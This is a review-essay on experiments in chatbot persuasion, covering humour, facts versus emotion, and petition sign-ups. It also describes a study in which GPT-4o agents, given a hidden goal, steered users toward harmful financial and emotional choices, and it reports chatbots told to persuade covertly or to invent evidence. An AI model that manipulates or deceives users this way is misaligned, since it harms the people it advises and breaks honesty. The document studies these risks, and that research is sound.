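People's brains responded differently to puns depending on whether they thought a human or an AI was joking. A word that doesn't fit its context normally produces a dip in the brain's electrical signal about 400 milliseconds later, which researchers use as a sign of the effort needed to make sense of the word. Puns deepened this dip by 1.31 microvolts compared with ordinary sentences when people thought a human was joking, but by only 0.26 when they thought it was an AI. A later response, linked to emotion and evaluation,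 was larger when they thought it was an AI. Rao and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into working out the AI's jokes, then reacted more strongly because they had expected little of it.

If that interpretation holds, it weakens the effort explanation for chatbots in particular, because a joke that takes less work to understand leaves people more capacity to argue back. But participants had up to ten seconds to guess each punchline before they saw it, and the smaller dip may reflect their reactions to wrong guesses. A study would need to record people's objections to an actual argument to show whether the difference matters for persuasion.

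A single humorous message can increase liking and involvement. In *Should Your Chatbot Joke?*, Lekaviciute, Auruskeviciene and Reardon (2023) sent people to an invented online gift shop where a chatbot greeted them with either a humorous or a neutral message. On seven-point scales, the humorous greeting raised engagement by 0.74 points, feelings of connection to the chatbot by 0.54, and willingness to leave an email address by 0.58.

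The last result is the closest to persuasion, but it measures only what participants said they would do. The chatbot never asked for an address, because the researchers thought people would be reluctant to give a real one to a fictional shop. They also dropped more than half of the 227 participants from the analysis, many because they hadn't followed the instruction to tell the chatbot they were looking for a gift. Excluding people for what they did after reading the greeting can make the two groups less comparable, since the greeting may have affected who followed the instruction. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) treat humour as one dimension of a chatbot's personality and likewise measured users' experience of the chatbot. Across three experiments, changing the personality affected users' satisfaction, their sense of social presence and their intention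 to keep using the chatbot.

*When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) found that humour had no reliable effect on readers' empathy or on how relatable, relevant or authentic they found a story. All the estimates were slightly negative. In the study, 31 adults aged 61 to 82 each read four stories in which a supposed peer struggled with a health habit. A language model wrote all the stories, two of them with gentle humour, and separate raters judged the humorous ones funnier by about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Unlike humour, fitting a story to the reader's own difficulties did make it feel more relevant, by 0.58 points out of 7.

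Ratings were so high in every version that they had little room to rise, and a sample of 31 could easily miss a small effect. One reader said that humour made a narrator "more likable". Another enjoyed a funny story but felt more for the narrator of a serious one, whose situation was familiar. A third liked the humour at first and then tired of the style. Repetition could be a bigger problem for a chatbot that someone talks to every day.

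*Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* (Sun, Teljeur and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of these studies to measure behaviour, and the most favourable to humour. The researchers divided 66 people into three groups for ten days. One group had five conversations about exercise with a humorous chatbot, another had five with a serious chatbot, and the third had none. GPT-4 rewrote the serious script to make the humorous one. For example, the serious chatbot asked what had kept the user from a step goal, while the humorous one asked whether her feet were on strike for higher wages.

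Users of the humorous chatbot averaged 8,349 steps a day, against 6,210 for the serious chatbot and 6,466 for no chatbot. They also found the conversations more engaging. Their motivation to exercise, the study's closest measure of attitude, was no higher. Most people already think exercise is good for them, so the jokes may have helped users keep up with a programme they agreed with, which is useful to a health service but different from convincing someone who disagrees.

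Greater engagement may explain only part of the effect, although Sun and colleagues conclude that it explained all of it. They attribute about 720 extra steps to engagement and about 1,470 to everything else. The larger figure was not statistically significant, but with only about 22 people per group, that doesn't mean it was zero. The humorous chatbot also gave fun facts that the serious one didn't, so some of the benefit may have come from the facts rather than the jokes.

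### The experiment that is missing

The large studies of AI persuasion did not test humour, though it would have been easy to add a humorous version to any of the designs described here. None of the eight instructions in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues called for jokes. Humour is also missing from the 27 strategies coded in the *Nature* study of voters and from the four styles of argument that Sheen compared. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots from four companies on immigration and the minimum wage, with either a general instruction to persuade or an instruction to use information.

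A good test would keep the factual claims the same with and without humour, because jokes might crowd out claims if a chatbot were simply told to be funny. Researchers could give every version the same list of claims to work through and record which ones each participant saw. One group would get only the claims, and another would get the claims with related jokes. A third would get the claims with friendly but unfunny remarks of the same length as the jokes, because otherwise a benefit of warmth could be mistaken for a benefit of humour. A control group would have a neutral chat about something else.

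Half the participants in each persuasive group should get strong arguments and half weak ones. The proposed mechanisms then predict different results, at least in their simplest forms:

| If jokes mainly... | With strong arguments | With weak arguments | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| distract people from thinking | less persuasive | more persuasive | no delayed gain |
| create liking or a good mood | more persuasive | more persuasive | the gain may fade |
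| make people discount the message | less persuasive | less persuasive | some influence may return |

Participants would rate the issue before the conversation, straight afterwards and a month later. In between, they would list their thoughts and report how funny the chatbot was, how amused they felt, how much they liked it and whether they thought it meant what it said. Asking separately about funniness and amusement would fill the gap that Miczo and Zhao found. The issues should include at least one where the chatbot warns of a danger and one where it promises a benefit, since making an issue seem trivial should weaken the warning more.

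The measurement after a month needs careful interpretation, because a "sleeper effect" can mean either that a message's influence grows or that it fades more slowly than another message's. Suppose the serious chatbot's effect falls from 8 points on the day to 5 a month later. A rise in the joking chatbot's effect from 5 points to 7 would be a sleeper effect in the first sense, and a fall from 5 to 4 would be one in the second. Only the first result would show that a joke people had dismissed could change their minds later.

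The study should also ask participants to do something, such as sign a petition. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on opinions did not reliably predict effects on actions, and the exercise study is slight evidence that humour might affect behaviour more than attitudes.

The number of people needed depends on how much the jokes add. If they add 0.24 SD, as the 89 older studies suggest, about 270 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect from the final ratings alone. An effect of 0.1 SD would require nearly 1,600 per group, and testing whether the effect differs between strong and weak arguments would require several times as many people in total. Even that experiment would be much smaller than the one that has already compared eight serious ways of arguing.

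## Whether emotional appeals change attitudes more than facts do

In the largest experiments, chatbots instructed to supply facts changed political opinions more than those instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's values. Chatbots lost more than half of their influence when researchers forbade them to use facts. But neither of the two studies told a chatbot to frighten people or make them feel guilty, so while they are strong evidence that facts persuade, they are much weaker evidence that emotion doesn't.

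### How feelings and stories could persuade

Psychologists who study persuasion usually treat each emotion separately, because each goes with a different judgement about the situation and motivates different actions.

People feel fear when they judge that something bad may happen. They can respond by dealing with the danger or by easing the fear, for example by changing the subject or deciding that the warning is overblown. In the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, their response depends on whether they think they can do something effective about the danger. The resident in the school-road example should therefore be more receptive to a warning about collisions if she believes that closing the road would prevent them.

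*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled experiments with about 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 SD on attitudes, intentions and behaviour taken together. In the school-road example, that would be about 7 points.

People feel guilty when they think they have done something wrong or are about to. Guilt makes them want to put things right, which in the example means supporting the closure. But the resident will feel guilty only if she accepts the accusation. If she thinks it is unfair, she may get angry with the chatbot instead, and she can say so in the conversation.

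Anger involves blaming someone, and it tends to make people surer of themselves and keen to see the culprit stopped or punished, which may not be the persuader's aim. A chatbot that describes drivers speeding past children might persuade the resident to support speed cameras without changing her view of the closure.

Enthusiasm is the feeling that things are going well. According to affective intelligence theory, an influential account in political psychology, it strengthens commitments that people already have, while anxiety makes them stop and look for new information. If so, a cheerful picture of calm mornings at the school gate would rally parents who already support closing the road to cars but do little to persuade a driver who opposes it.

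A story can stir emotions, and it may also persuade by absorbing people. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who studied this absorption in 2000, called it transportation. Someone caught up in a story has less attention for objections, and a person's experience is harder to object to than a statistic. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found a correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and attitudes that agreed with it, equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.39 standard deviations.

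Neither average shows that emotion changes attitudes more than evidence does, because most of the studies compared a frightening message with a milder one or none, and a story with no story. A chatbot's story is also less suited to absorbing people than a film, because it stops every few sentences for the user to type a reply.

### Eight instructions compared

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several approaches to persuasion in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They used 19 models and covered 707 political issues, including whether to pay for expensive Alzheimer's drugs and whether to let the police use live facial recognition. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

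Every model was instructed to persuade the user without admitting it, and was then given one of the eight instructions. The basic instruction, only to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.34 points relative to the control group. The instruction to use information moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27 per cent more.

The table compares each instruction with the basic one. The last two columns cover only the third experiment, which used four commercial models: GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o.

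| Instruction | What it asked for | Effect compared with basic, all experiments (pp) | Effect compared with basic, third experiment (pp) | Checkable claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts and evidence, not emotional appeals | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Any combination of the other tactics | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Many reasons, and rebuttals of objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
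| Norms | Signs that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | "Be as persuasive as you can" | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Moving personal stories, with facts woven in | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Links between the policy and the user's values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listening first, arguing later | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The gap of nearly 4 points between the best and worst instructions is large for this kind of research. In the same experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, and tailoring the conversation to the user's personal details added 0.43. In the first round of conversations, however, the debate instruction did slightly better than the information instruction, at 1.97 points above basic compared with 1.41.

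Storytelling was about as persuasive as the basic instruction overall. It did slightly better in two of the four rounds of conversations and slightly worse in the other two, and chance could explain each difference.

The storytelling instruction was also the closest of the eight to an emotional appeal, because it called for "specific, emotional details". None called for fear, guilt or anger, although the debate instruction listed "crisis" among 13 possible themes. In the later petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues told models to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid imagery, but they were mainly interested in whether people signed.

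The storytelling instruction also had a disadvantage, because it required the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online. The model had to invent this person, and the consent form had already warned participants that they might be talking to an AI. People have good reason to doubt a chatbot's story about a mother it met last week, but they might react differently to the same story from a neighbour.

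The two least effective instructions both had the model begin by asking about the user's views or values. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that human canvassers using a similar method on doorsteps produced lasting changes in attitudes. Chatbots may therefore have done poorly with it because the opening questions left less time for argument in a conversation of about seven turns, or because people are indifferent to being heard by a machine.

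Comparing instructions also tests how well models follow them. GPT-4o rated a sample of 1,000 conversations and found that models used the tactic they were told to use more than any other. But no human checked those ratings, and they measure how much a model used a tactic, not how skilfully. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that psychological strategies may be at a particular disadvantage when an AI uses them, for example if people think it has less empathy. They say that their results do not show that such strategies are less effective in general.

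### Counting the claims

The success of the information instruction is usually explained by the number of facts it added to the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this as information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot made. This would include a statement like "Traffic at the gate fell by half" but not "everyone deserves a safe walk to school". GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87).

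Instructions that produced more claims generally produced more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. But there were only eight instructions to compare, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, and the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect.

A second measure gives a similar result. Instructions that led people to agree more strongly that they had "learned a lot" also changed more opinions (correlation 0.90, interval 0.55 to 1.00). This measure avoids any bias in GPT-4o's claim counts, but people may say they learned a lot because they found the conversation convincing.

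Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across models, training methods and instructions, and 75 per cent among commercial models. Other influences could account for the rest, and some of the detailed results suggest where they might be.

In the third experiment, the norms instruction led models to make nearly three times as many claims as the basic instruction, but it persuaded people slightly less. Storytelling also produced more claims without being more persuasive. Perhaps a fact about who supports a policy is less convincing than a fact about the policy itself, or perhaps the way the claims were presented put people off.

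A comparison between models also raises doubt that adding claims, whatever their quality, is enough to make a model more persuasive. Under the information instruction, GPT-4.5 made about 11 more claims per conversation than the older version of GPT-4o, and its effect was 5.1 points larger. Grok-3 made about 24 more claims than the older GPT-4o, but its effect was only 1.4 points larger. Grok-3's claims were also about 40 percentage points less likely to be accurate, which may have made them less convincing. But the models differ in many other ways, so accuracy may not be the reason.

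In the second experiment, the researchers also had a separate model score at least 12 possible replies at every turn and send the one it predicted would persuade the user most. With the open models, which anyone can download and modify, this increased the effect by 2.32 points. It also increased the number of claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues present as further evidence for the role of information.

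But the increase was only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15 per cent of the gain. The rest must have come from better-chosen claims, or from something a count of claims doesn't capture, such as tone, timing or emotion. To find out, someone would have to compare the replies the scoring model chose with those it rejected.

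The models were also less accurate when instructed to provide information. Under that instruction, 62 per cent of claims by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in the third experiment, the figures were 72 and 82 per cent. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web rated 81 per cent of claims across all conversations as accurate.

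The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever a lie would work better than the truth. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive than under the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test of lying, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points.

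A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on attitudes remained. This figure combines the results for all the instructions, so it can't show whether the effects of facts last longer than those of stories.

### Taking the facts away

The *Nature* study of voters (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach, removing facts. In its first experiment, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Two language models then scored the conversations for 27 persuasion strategies, rating each as absent (0), partly present (0.5) or fully present (1). The list of strategies came partly from an AI model's suggestions and partly from earlier research on political persuasion.

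The list covered several emotional strategies, including stirring anger or enthusiasm, telling stories, and associating a candidate with things people already like or dislike. It had no entries for fear or guilt. Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of a change in preference. Emotional appeals, attempts to pre-empt objections and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive.

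Vargiu and Nai reviewed the study before publication, and their report is in the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the title of an earlier version. They asked whether it was surprising that the chatbots were polite, factual and personal, since the prompt had told them to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". A chatbot that follows this prompt will seldom try to make anyone angry, so researchers have little chance to measure the effect of that tactic.

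Another reviewer objected that the evidence about strategies was only correlational. Lin and colleagues recognised one version of this problem and left "address objections" off the list because a chatbot does more of it with users who are already resisting. The same could be true of strategies they kept on the list, such as empathetic listening.

The version of the paper that these reviewers first read covered only American experiments. Later experiments, run before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, provide much better evidence because they randomly varied whether the chatbot could use specific facts. Some participants talked to a chatbot with the usual prompt, while others talked to one told to keep things general and not to use specific facts about the candidate's qualifications or policies.

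In Canada, 1,530 people rated their preference from 0 (Mark Carney) to 100 (Pierre Poilievre). With the usual prompt, those who talked to a pro-Poilievre chatbot ended up 10.0 points closer to Poilievre than those who talked to a pro-Carney one. When the chatbots didn't use facts, the gap was 4.2 points. In the Polish experiment, with 2,118 participants, forbidding facts reduced the gap between the two candidates' chatbots from 9.9 points to 2.2. Each gap compares chatbots that pushed people in opposite directions, so a typical chatbot with facts moved people by about 5 points.

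The effect on voting intentions was less consistent. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after they talked to a supportive chatbot that used facts, and by 2.5 points after they talked to one that didn't. For Carney, the difference between the chatbots with and without facts was smaller and could have been due to chance. In Poland, forbidding the chatbot from using facts made no clear difference to how people said they would vote in the first round.

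Even the experiments on candidate preference varied more than the chatbot's use of facts. The usual Canadian prompt told the chatbot to use "compelling arguments, analogies, and metaphors" and to counter objections. The no-facts prompt kept the analogies and metaphors but dropped the arguments and the instruction to counter objections. In both countries, the no-facts chatbots rebutted fewer objections in advance and asked fewer thought-provoking questions, so some of the lost influence may have come from those changes. Rebuttals and facts are hard to separate, since a chatbot can do little to address the resident's worry about the level crossing without information about it.

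The no-facts prompt also didn't replace the facts with anything. It still required a positive, respectful tone, which rules out most appeals to fear or anger. A campaign that gave up on evidence would be more likely to try to scare or enrage people than to talk pleasantly in generalities. These experiments measure how much less persuasive a polite chatbot is without facts, so they can't establish how persuasive an angry one would have been.

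The Polish experiment also tested two other changes to the prompt. One stopped the chatbot from tailoring its replies to the participant, which led it to tell fewer stories, build less rapport and listen less empathetically. The other gave it less specific advice about how to persuade, which mainly reduced its storytelling. The gap between the two candidates' chatbots shrank by 1.6 points with the first change and 1.8 with the second, compared with 7.7 when the prompt forbade facts.

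Both of the smaller reductions could be due to chance, but the intervals around them are wide enough to include a loss of up to about 6 points. So this is fairly good evidence that stories and rapport mattered less than facts in these conversations, but it doesn't show that stories and rapport had no effect.

### Delivery and time

If content matters most, changing only how a chatbot delivers a message should make little difference. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial American issues to isolate two features of delivery: customisation, or fitting a message to the recipient, and elaboration, which they encouraged by having people interact with the model. Neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

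This fits the view that facts account for most of the persuasion, but it doesn't test the effect of emotion, since a tailored message can be as unemotional as a generic one. The result on interaction also conflicts with the larger 2025 experiments, in which conversations changed opinions more than written messages did. Hackenburg and colleagues point out the contrast with smaller studies such as this one, which can easily miss a difference of 3 points. Both results could also hold if conversation helps mainly by letting the model make more claims, because interaction that adds no information would then add little persuasion.

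The best evidence for stories comes from Sheen's kidney-market experiment, which used the older model GPT-3.5 and 632 participants. Sheen tested four styles of argument, including an emotional one, and only the story-based style still had a detectable effect seven weeks later.

One plausible reason is that people may remember what happened to a particular patient long after they have forgotten the average wait for a kidney. In the school-road example, the resident might forget the six-week trial by summer but still remember a boy who now walks to school alone.

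But the result is fragile. Many participants had dropped out by the seventh week, and those who returned may have differed from those who didn't. Testing four styles also made it more likely that at least one would appear to have a lasting effect by chance. And finding an effect for stories but none for the other styles doesn't show that stories did better. Suppose that half of the roughly 120 people in each group had left and that ratings had an SD of 25 points. In a comparison of final ratings alone, two styles would have to differ by about 13 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and most entire conversations change ratings by less than that.

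Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and found no advantage for storytelling, but they made that comparison straight after the conversation. Both findings could be right if stories are no more persuasive than other arguments at first but their effect fades more slowly. A follow-up could test this directly by comparing instructions to the chatbot, with groups as large as those in the 2025 experiments.

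### Facts that carry feelings

These comparisons all assume that researchers can tell a fact from an emotional appeal, which is often impossible. Suppose the chatbot tells the resident that a car hit a seven-year-old outside the school in March. The claim is checkable, so it adds to the information density of the conversation. It is also frightening, and it may make her feel guilty if she drives that way every morning. A model could follow the information instruction exactly, avoid every emotional phrase and still persuade her mainly through fear.

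The storytelling instruction told models to include facts in their stories, and models that followed it in the third experiment made about seven checkable claims per conversation. The 2025 experiments therefore compared mixtures of facts and emotion, and the mixtures with more facts generally did better. Some of those facts may have persuaded people because of how they made them feel.

Fear appeals also depend on information. In Witte's account, a person has to believe both that the danger is real and that the remedy would help, and evidence can support both beliefs. A campaigner therefore doesn't have to choose between facts and feelings, and can use the most alarming facts available. This makes the conclusion that people respond to reason less reassuring, because a chatbot can mislead them using only accurate facts, chosen for the alarm they cause.

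Researchers could test whether emotion adds to persuasion by having chatbots present the same claims with and without emotional language, as in the test proposed for jokes. They could also compare alarming facts with equally relevant but duller ones, stating both in neutral language. If the alarming facts changed attitudes more, part of the effect that the 2025 experiments attributed to information would be due to emotion.

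## Whether emotional and social tactics move people to act

In the largest experiments on whether chatbots can get people to act, a conversation of about seven minutes made British adults much more likely to sign a real petition. Every tactic the researchers compared worked. Emotional appeals did better than some and worse than others. Facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures, even though they do much to change opinions.

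### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political scientists use the term mobilisation for getting people to act, which doesn't require changing their opinions. Suppose some parents start a petition for the school-road closure. A resident who opposes the closure is unlikely to sign unless somebody changes her mind. But a neighbour who already supports it might not sign either, perhaps because he hasn't heard of the petition or doubts that one more name will matter.

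A chatbot can change people's opinions without changing their behaviour, or the reverse. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 residents support the closure. A chatbot that supplies facts raises the other 600 residents' support by one point on a seven-point scale. Average support rises by 0.6 points, but those 600 remain unconvinced and nobody new signs. A chatbot that only urges people to sign persuades 80 of the supporters to do so, which raises the signing rate by 8 percentage points without changing average support. Which chatbot appears to work therefore depends on whether a researcher measures opinions or signatures.

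Political campaigns have long used emotion to mobilise people. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes emails, texts and advertisements that stir fear, anger, hope or solidarity to get voters to donate or sign something. It presents the recent findings about facts as a challenge to this practice. But those findings are about opinions, and many campaign emails go to people who already agree, so the findings could be correct and emotional appeals could still get supporters to act.

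Social pressure can mobilise people too. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer reported in 2008 that turnout in a Michigan election rose by about 8 percentage points among people who were told by letter that their neighbours would learn who had voted. *Motivating future voters* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who saw a social "I Voted" message were more likely to vote, but the message came with other information, so its own effect can't be isolated. Neither result is easy to apply to a private chat.

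### Real petitions and small donations

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their two petition experiments in September 2025 and March 2026. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, some of whom took part twice. Each experiment used eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs.

As in the opinion experiments, participants gave ratings before and after the conversation. They rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it. Those willing to sign could go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and click a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The control group had the same opportunity to sign after its neutral chat.

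The first experiment, with 8,000 participants, measured four kinds of action:

- Signing the petition rose by 12.8 percentage points.
- People gave the organisation 8p more, on average, from a bonus worth between 50p and £4.
- They were 11.3 points more likely to leave money they had raised with that organisation when they could have switched it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- They made 2.3 more clicks in a dull task that allowed up to 100, each of which raised 3p. Without the child poverty petition, chance could explain this result.

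The chatbots therefore had their least dependable effect on the most tedious act.

In the second experiment, with 9,950 participants and newer models, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that the share who signed rose from about 21 per cent to about 40 per cent. Participants were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the petition's organisation. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that their own effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of doorstep canvassing and direct messages.

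### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people hearing each. The examples in the table are invented.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | School-road version | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | Any of the lines below | +23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | "When we finish here, will you go straight to the petition page?" | +21.2 |
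| Commitment escalation | Draw out small commitments that lead up to a pledge | "So you want the gate to be safe. Would you back a trial? Would you sign for one?" | +20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | "Picture a six-year-old caught between two reversing cars." | +16.2 to +20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how it would feel not to have acted | "If the vote is lost by a few names, how will you feel about yours?" | +16.2 to +20.6 |
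| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You're obviously someone who does more than complain." | +16.2 to +20.6 |
| Facts about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | "The council debates any petition with 500 names, and this has 480." | +16.2 to +20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Supply new facts, evidence and expert findings | "Traffic at the gate fell by half during the trial." | +16.2 |

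The average for all eight strategies was 19.7 points, which implies that emotional activation, anticipated regret, identity labelling and facts about impact averaged about 19. With groups of this size, chance alone could separate two equally good strategies by as much as 4 points, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The combined strategy's 7.5-point lead over facts about the issue is too large to attribute to chance alone, but its 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could be due to chance.

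The strategies differed much more in their effect on opinions. They increased support for the petition by between 0.02 and 0.25 standard deviations, with an average of 0.15. Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies, as it was in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

In the earlier petition experiment, facts about the issue raised signing by about 12 percentage points, and the other instructions, picked at random from a pool of 200, raised it by about 13. The facts had nearly three times as much effect on support as the other instructions did (0.20 SD against 0.07). A clear gap in signing appeared only in the second experiment, which compared facts with strategies meant to make people act.

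The two most effective single strategies both get a person to say what they will do. It is slightly odd that implementation intentions worked so well, because psychologists developed these plans to help people who mean to do something later and then forget, and participants could sign as soon as the conversation ended. Perhaps the planning helped mainly because it amounted to asking outright for the signature.

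None of the strategies centred on the claim that other people had signed, so the experiment can't show whether pressure to conform gets people to act. Commitment escalation and identity labelling come closest to social pressure. A resident who has just told a chatbot that she cares about safety may feel awkward about refusing to sign, and if it has called her a person of action, she may want to live up to that description. Both tactics could also work without social pressure, because she wants to be consistent.

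### Why opinions and signatures came apart

The kinds of conversation that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With only eight strategies to compare, the true correlation for strategies like these could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The evidence is enough to conclude that effects on opinion are an unsafe guide to effects on action, but not that the two are unrelated.

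In both experiments, conversations that participants said taught them more also changed their support more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85). But the correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative (−0.15 and −0.16) and could be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that persuading people differs from mobilising them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on action came mostly from those who had. Supporters have less room to move up a seven-point scale, but the researchers tested this and concluded that it couldn't account for the pattern. The comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Sun and colleagues' study also fits this explanation, since users of its funny exercise coach walked more without becoming more motivated to exercise.

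These results support one part of the case for feeling and attachment, the claim that opinion surveys miss important kinds of influence. Here a survey would have been a poor guide to which strategies worked best. The results support the rest of the case much less, because emotional activation and anticipated regret, the two strategies aimed most directly at feelings, did not stand out. Even facts about the issue had about two-thirds of the effect of the best strategy, so most of the influence must have come from something all eight conversations shared.

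Simply hearing about the petition may have led some people to sign. The control group's chat was unrelated to the cause, so the measured effects include any effect of a few minutes of neutral conversation about it. Researchers could measure how much the tactics add by including another group in which the chatbot described the petition and asked for a signature without using any strategy.

The acts also required little of participants. Signing takes a minute and brings some unwanted email, and the donations came out of money that participants had only just received. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test higher-stakes behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. Emotion might matter more there, because people need a stronger motive to give up an evening or overcome a fear of needles. But it might matter less if the feeling wears off before the appointment.

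Facts may work better when they are about the action rather than the cause. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI gave people concrete facts about what a donation would achieve for the charity. It raised the share of a £1 bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, 14.7 points more than the canvassers did. The money was real, but people could give at most £1. The study also had no AI making emotional appeals for the same charity, so we can't conclude that facts worked better than emotion would have.

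### Advice with a hidden aim

Few people are worse off for having signed a petition about trees. Sabour and colleagues studied a more worrying kind of influence, in which a chatbot steers people towards a choice that would harm them. They assigned 233 people to either financial or emotional decisions, and to one of three agents built on GPT-4o:

- A neutral agent gave unbiased help in the user's interest.
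- A manipulative agent had a hidden goal. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one.
- A strategy-enhanced agent had the same goal and points, plus a list of established psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

Participants considered three imaginary requests for advice, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The financial requests involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop, and the harmful options included a product that didn't exist and a cheap one with a costly subscription. The emotional requests concerned low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work, and the harmful options were withdrawing, venting or blaming oneself. Participants rated every option out of ten, talked to the agent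 for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

| Change in the preferred option | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, towards harm | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, towards harm | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for financial shifts towards harm (35.8 per cent with the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent with the one that had a hidden goal), but the effect size Sabour and colleagues report matches the figures in the table. Shifts towards harm also include switches from one harmful option to another, so not everyone counted had started with a good choice.

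The hidden goal made a large difference, but the list of tactics had no detectable effect. However, only about 39 people met each agent in each kind of decision. Even if all their decisions counted as independent, the study could have missed a rise or fall of about 12 percentage points in the rate of harmful shifts. The results for people's ratings were also mixed. The agent with the list affected ratings more than the one without it in financial decisions, but less in emotional decisions.

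The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using psychology, because both manipulative agents received the participant's personality scores and instructions to reason about the person's emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. The agent with the list also seldom used the harsher tactics on it. In emotional decisions, it used what the researchers call pleasure induction in 45.8 per cent of its replies and guilt in 5.1 per cent. A chatbot that relied on guilt might have had a quite different effect.

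Obvious tactics may also put people on their guard. In the financial decisions, 28.9 per cent of those who met the agent with the list said, without being asked, that it seemed to have an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those who met the agent without it. The difference is about six people, so this is only weak evidence. Most participants described even the manipulative agents as helpful.

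A person choosing a fitness tracker for somebody imaginary has little reason to resist bad advice, but a later experiment suggests that people don't become much harder to mislead when their own money is involved. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants a financial incentive to choose well between two providers of virtual index funds. The funds tracked the same index, but because of the fees, one provider would leave the investor with more money whatever the market did.

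Compared with having no advice, a chatbot promoting the worse provider lowered the share of people choosing the better one by 29.3 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the better provider raised it by 23.6 points. Participants followed the chatbot just as readily when they knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Hypothetical stakes are therefore unlikely to fully explain Sabour and colleagues' result, at least for financial decisions.

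The chatbot in the fund experiment mostly talked about fees, as human advisers did. Greubel and colleagues didn't compare this with an emotional pitch, so their study, too, is mainly evidence of what a biased adviser can do with ordinary-sounding arguments. Nobody has run an equivalent test, with real consequences, on quarrels or self-esteem, where harm would be much harder to undo than a lost bonus.

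### A gloomy chatbot and a cheerful one

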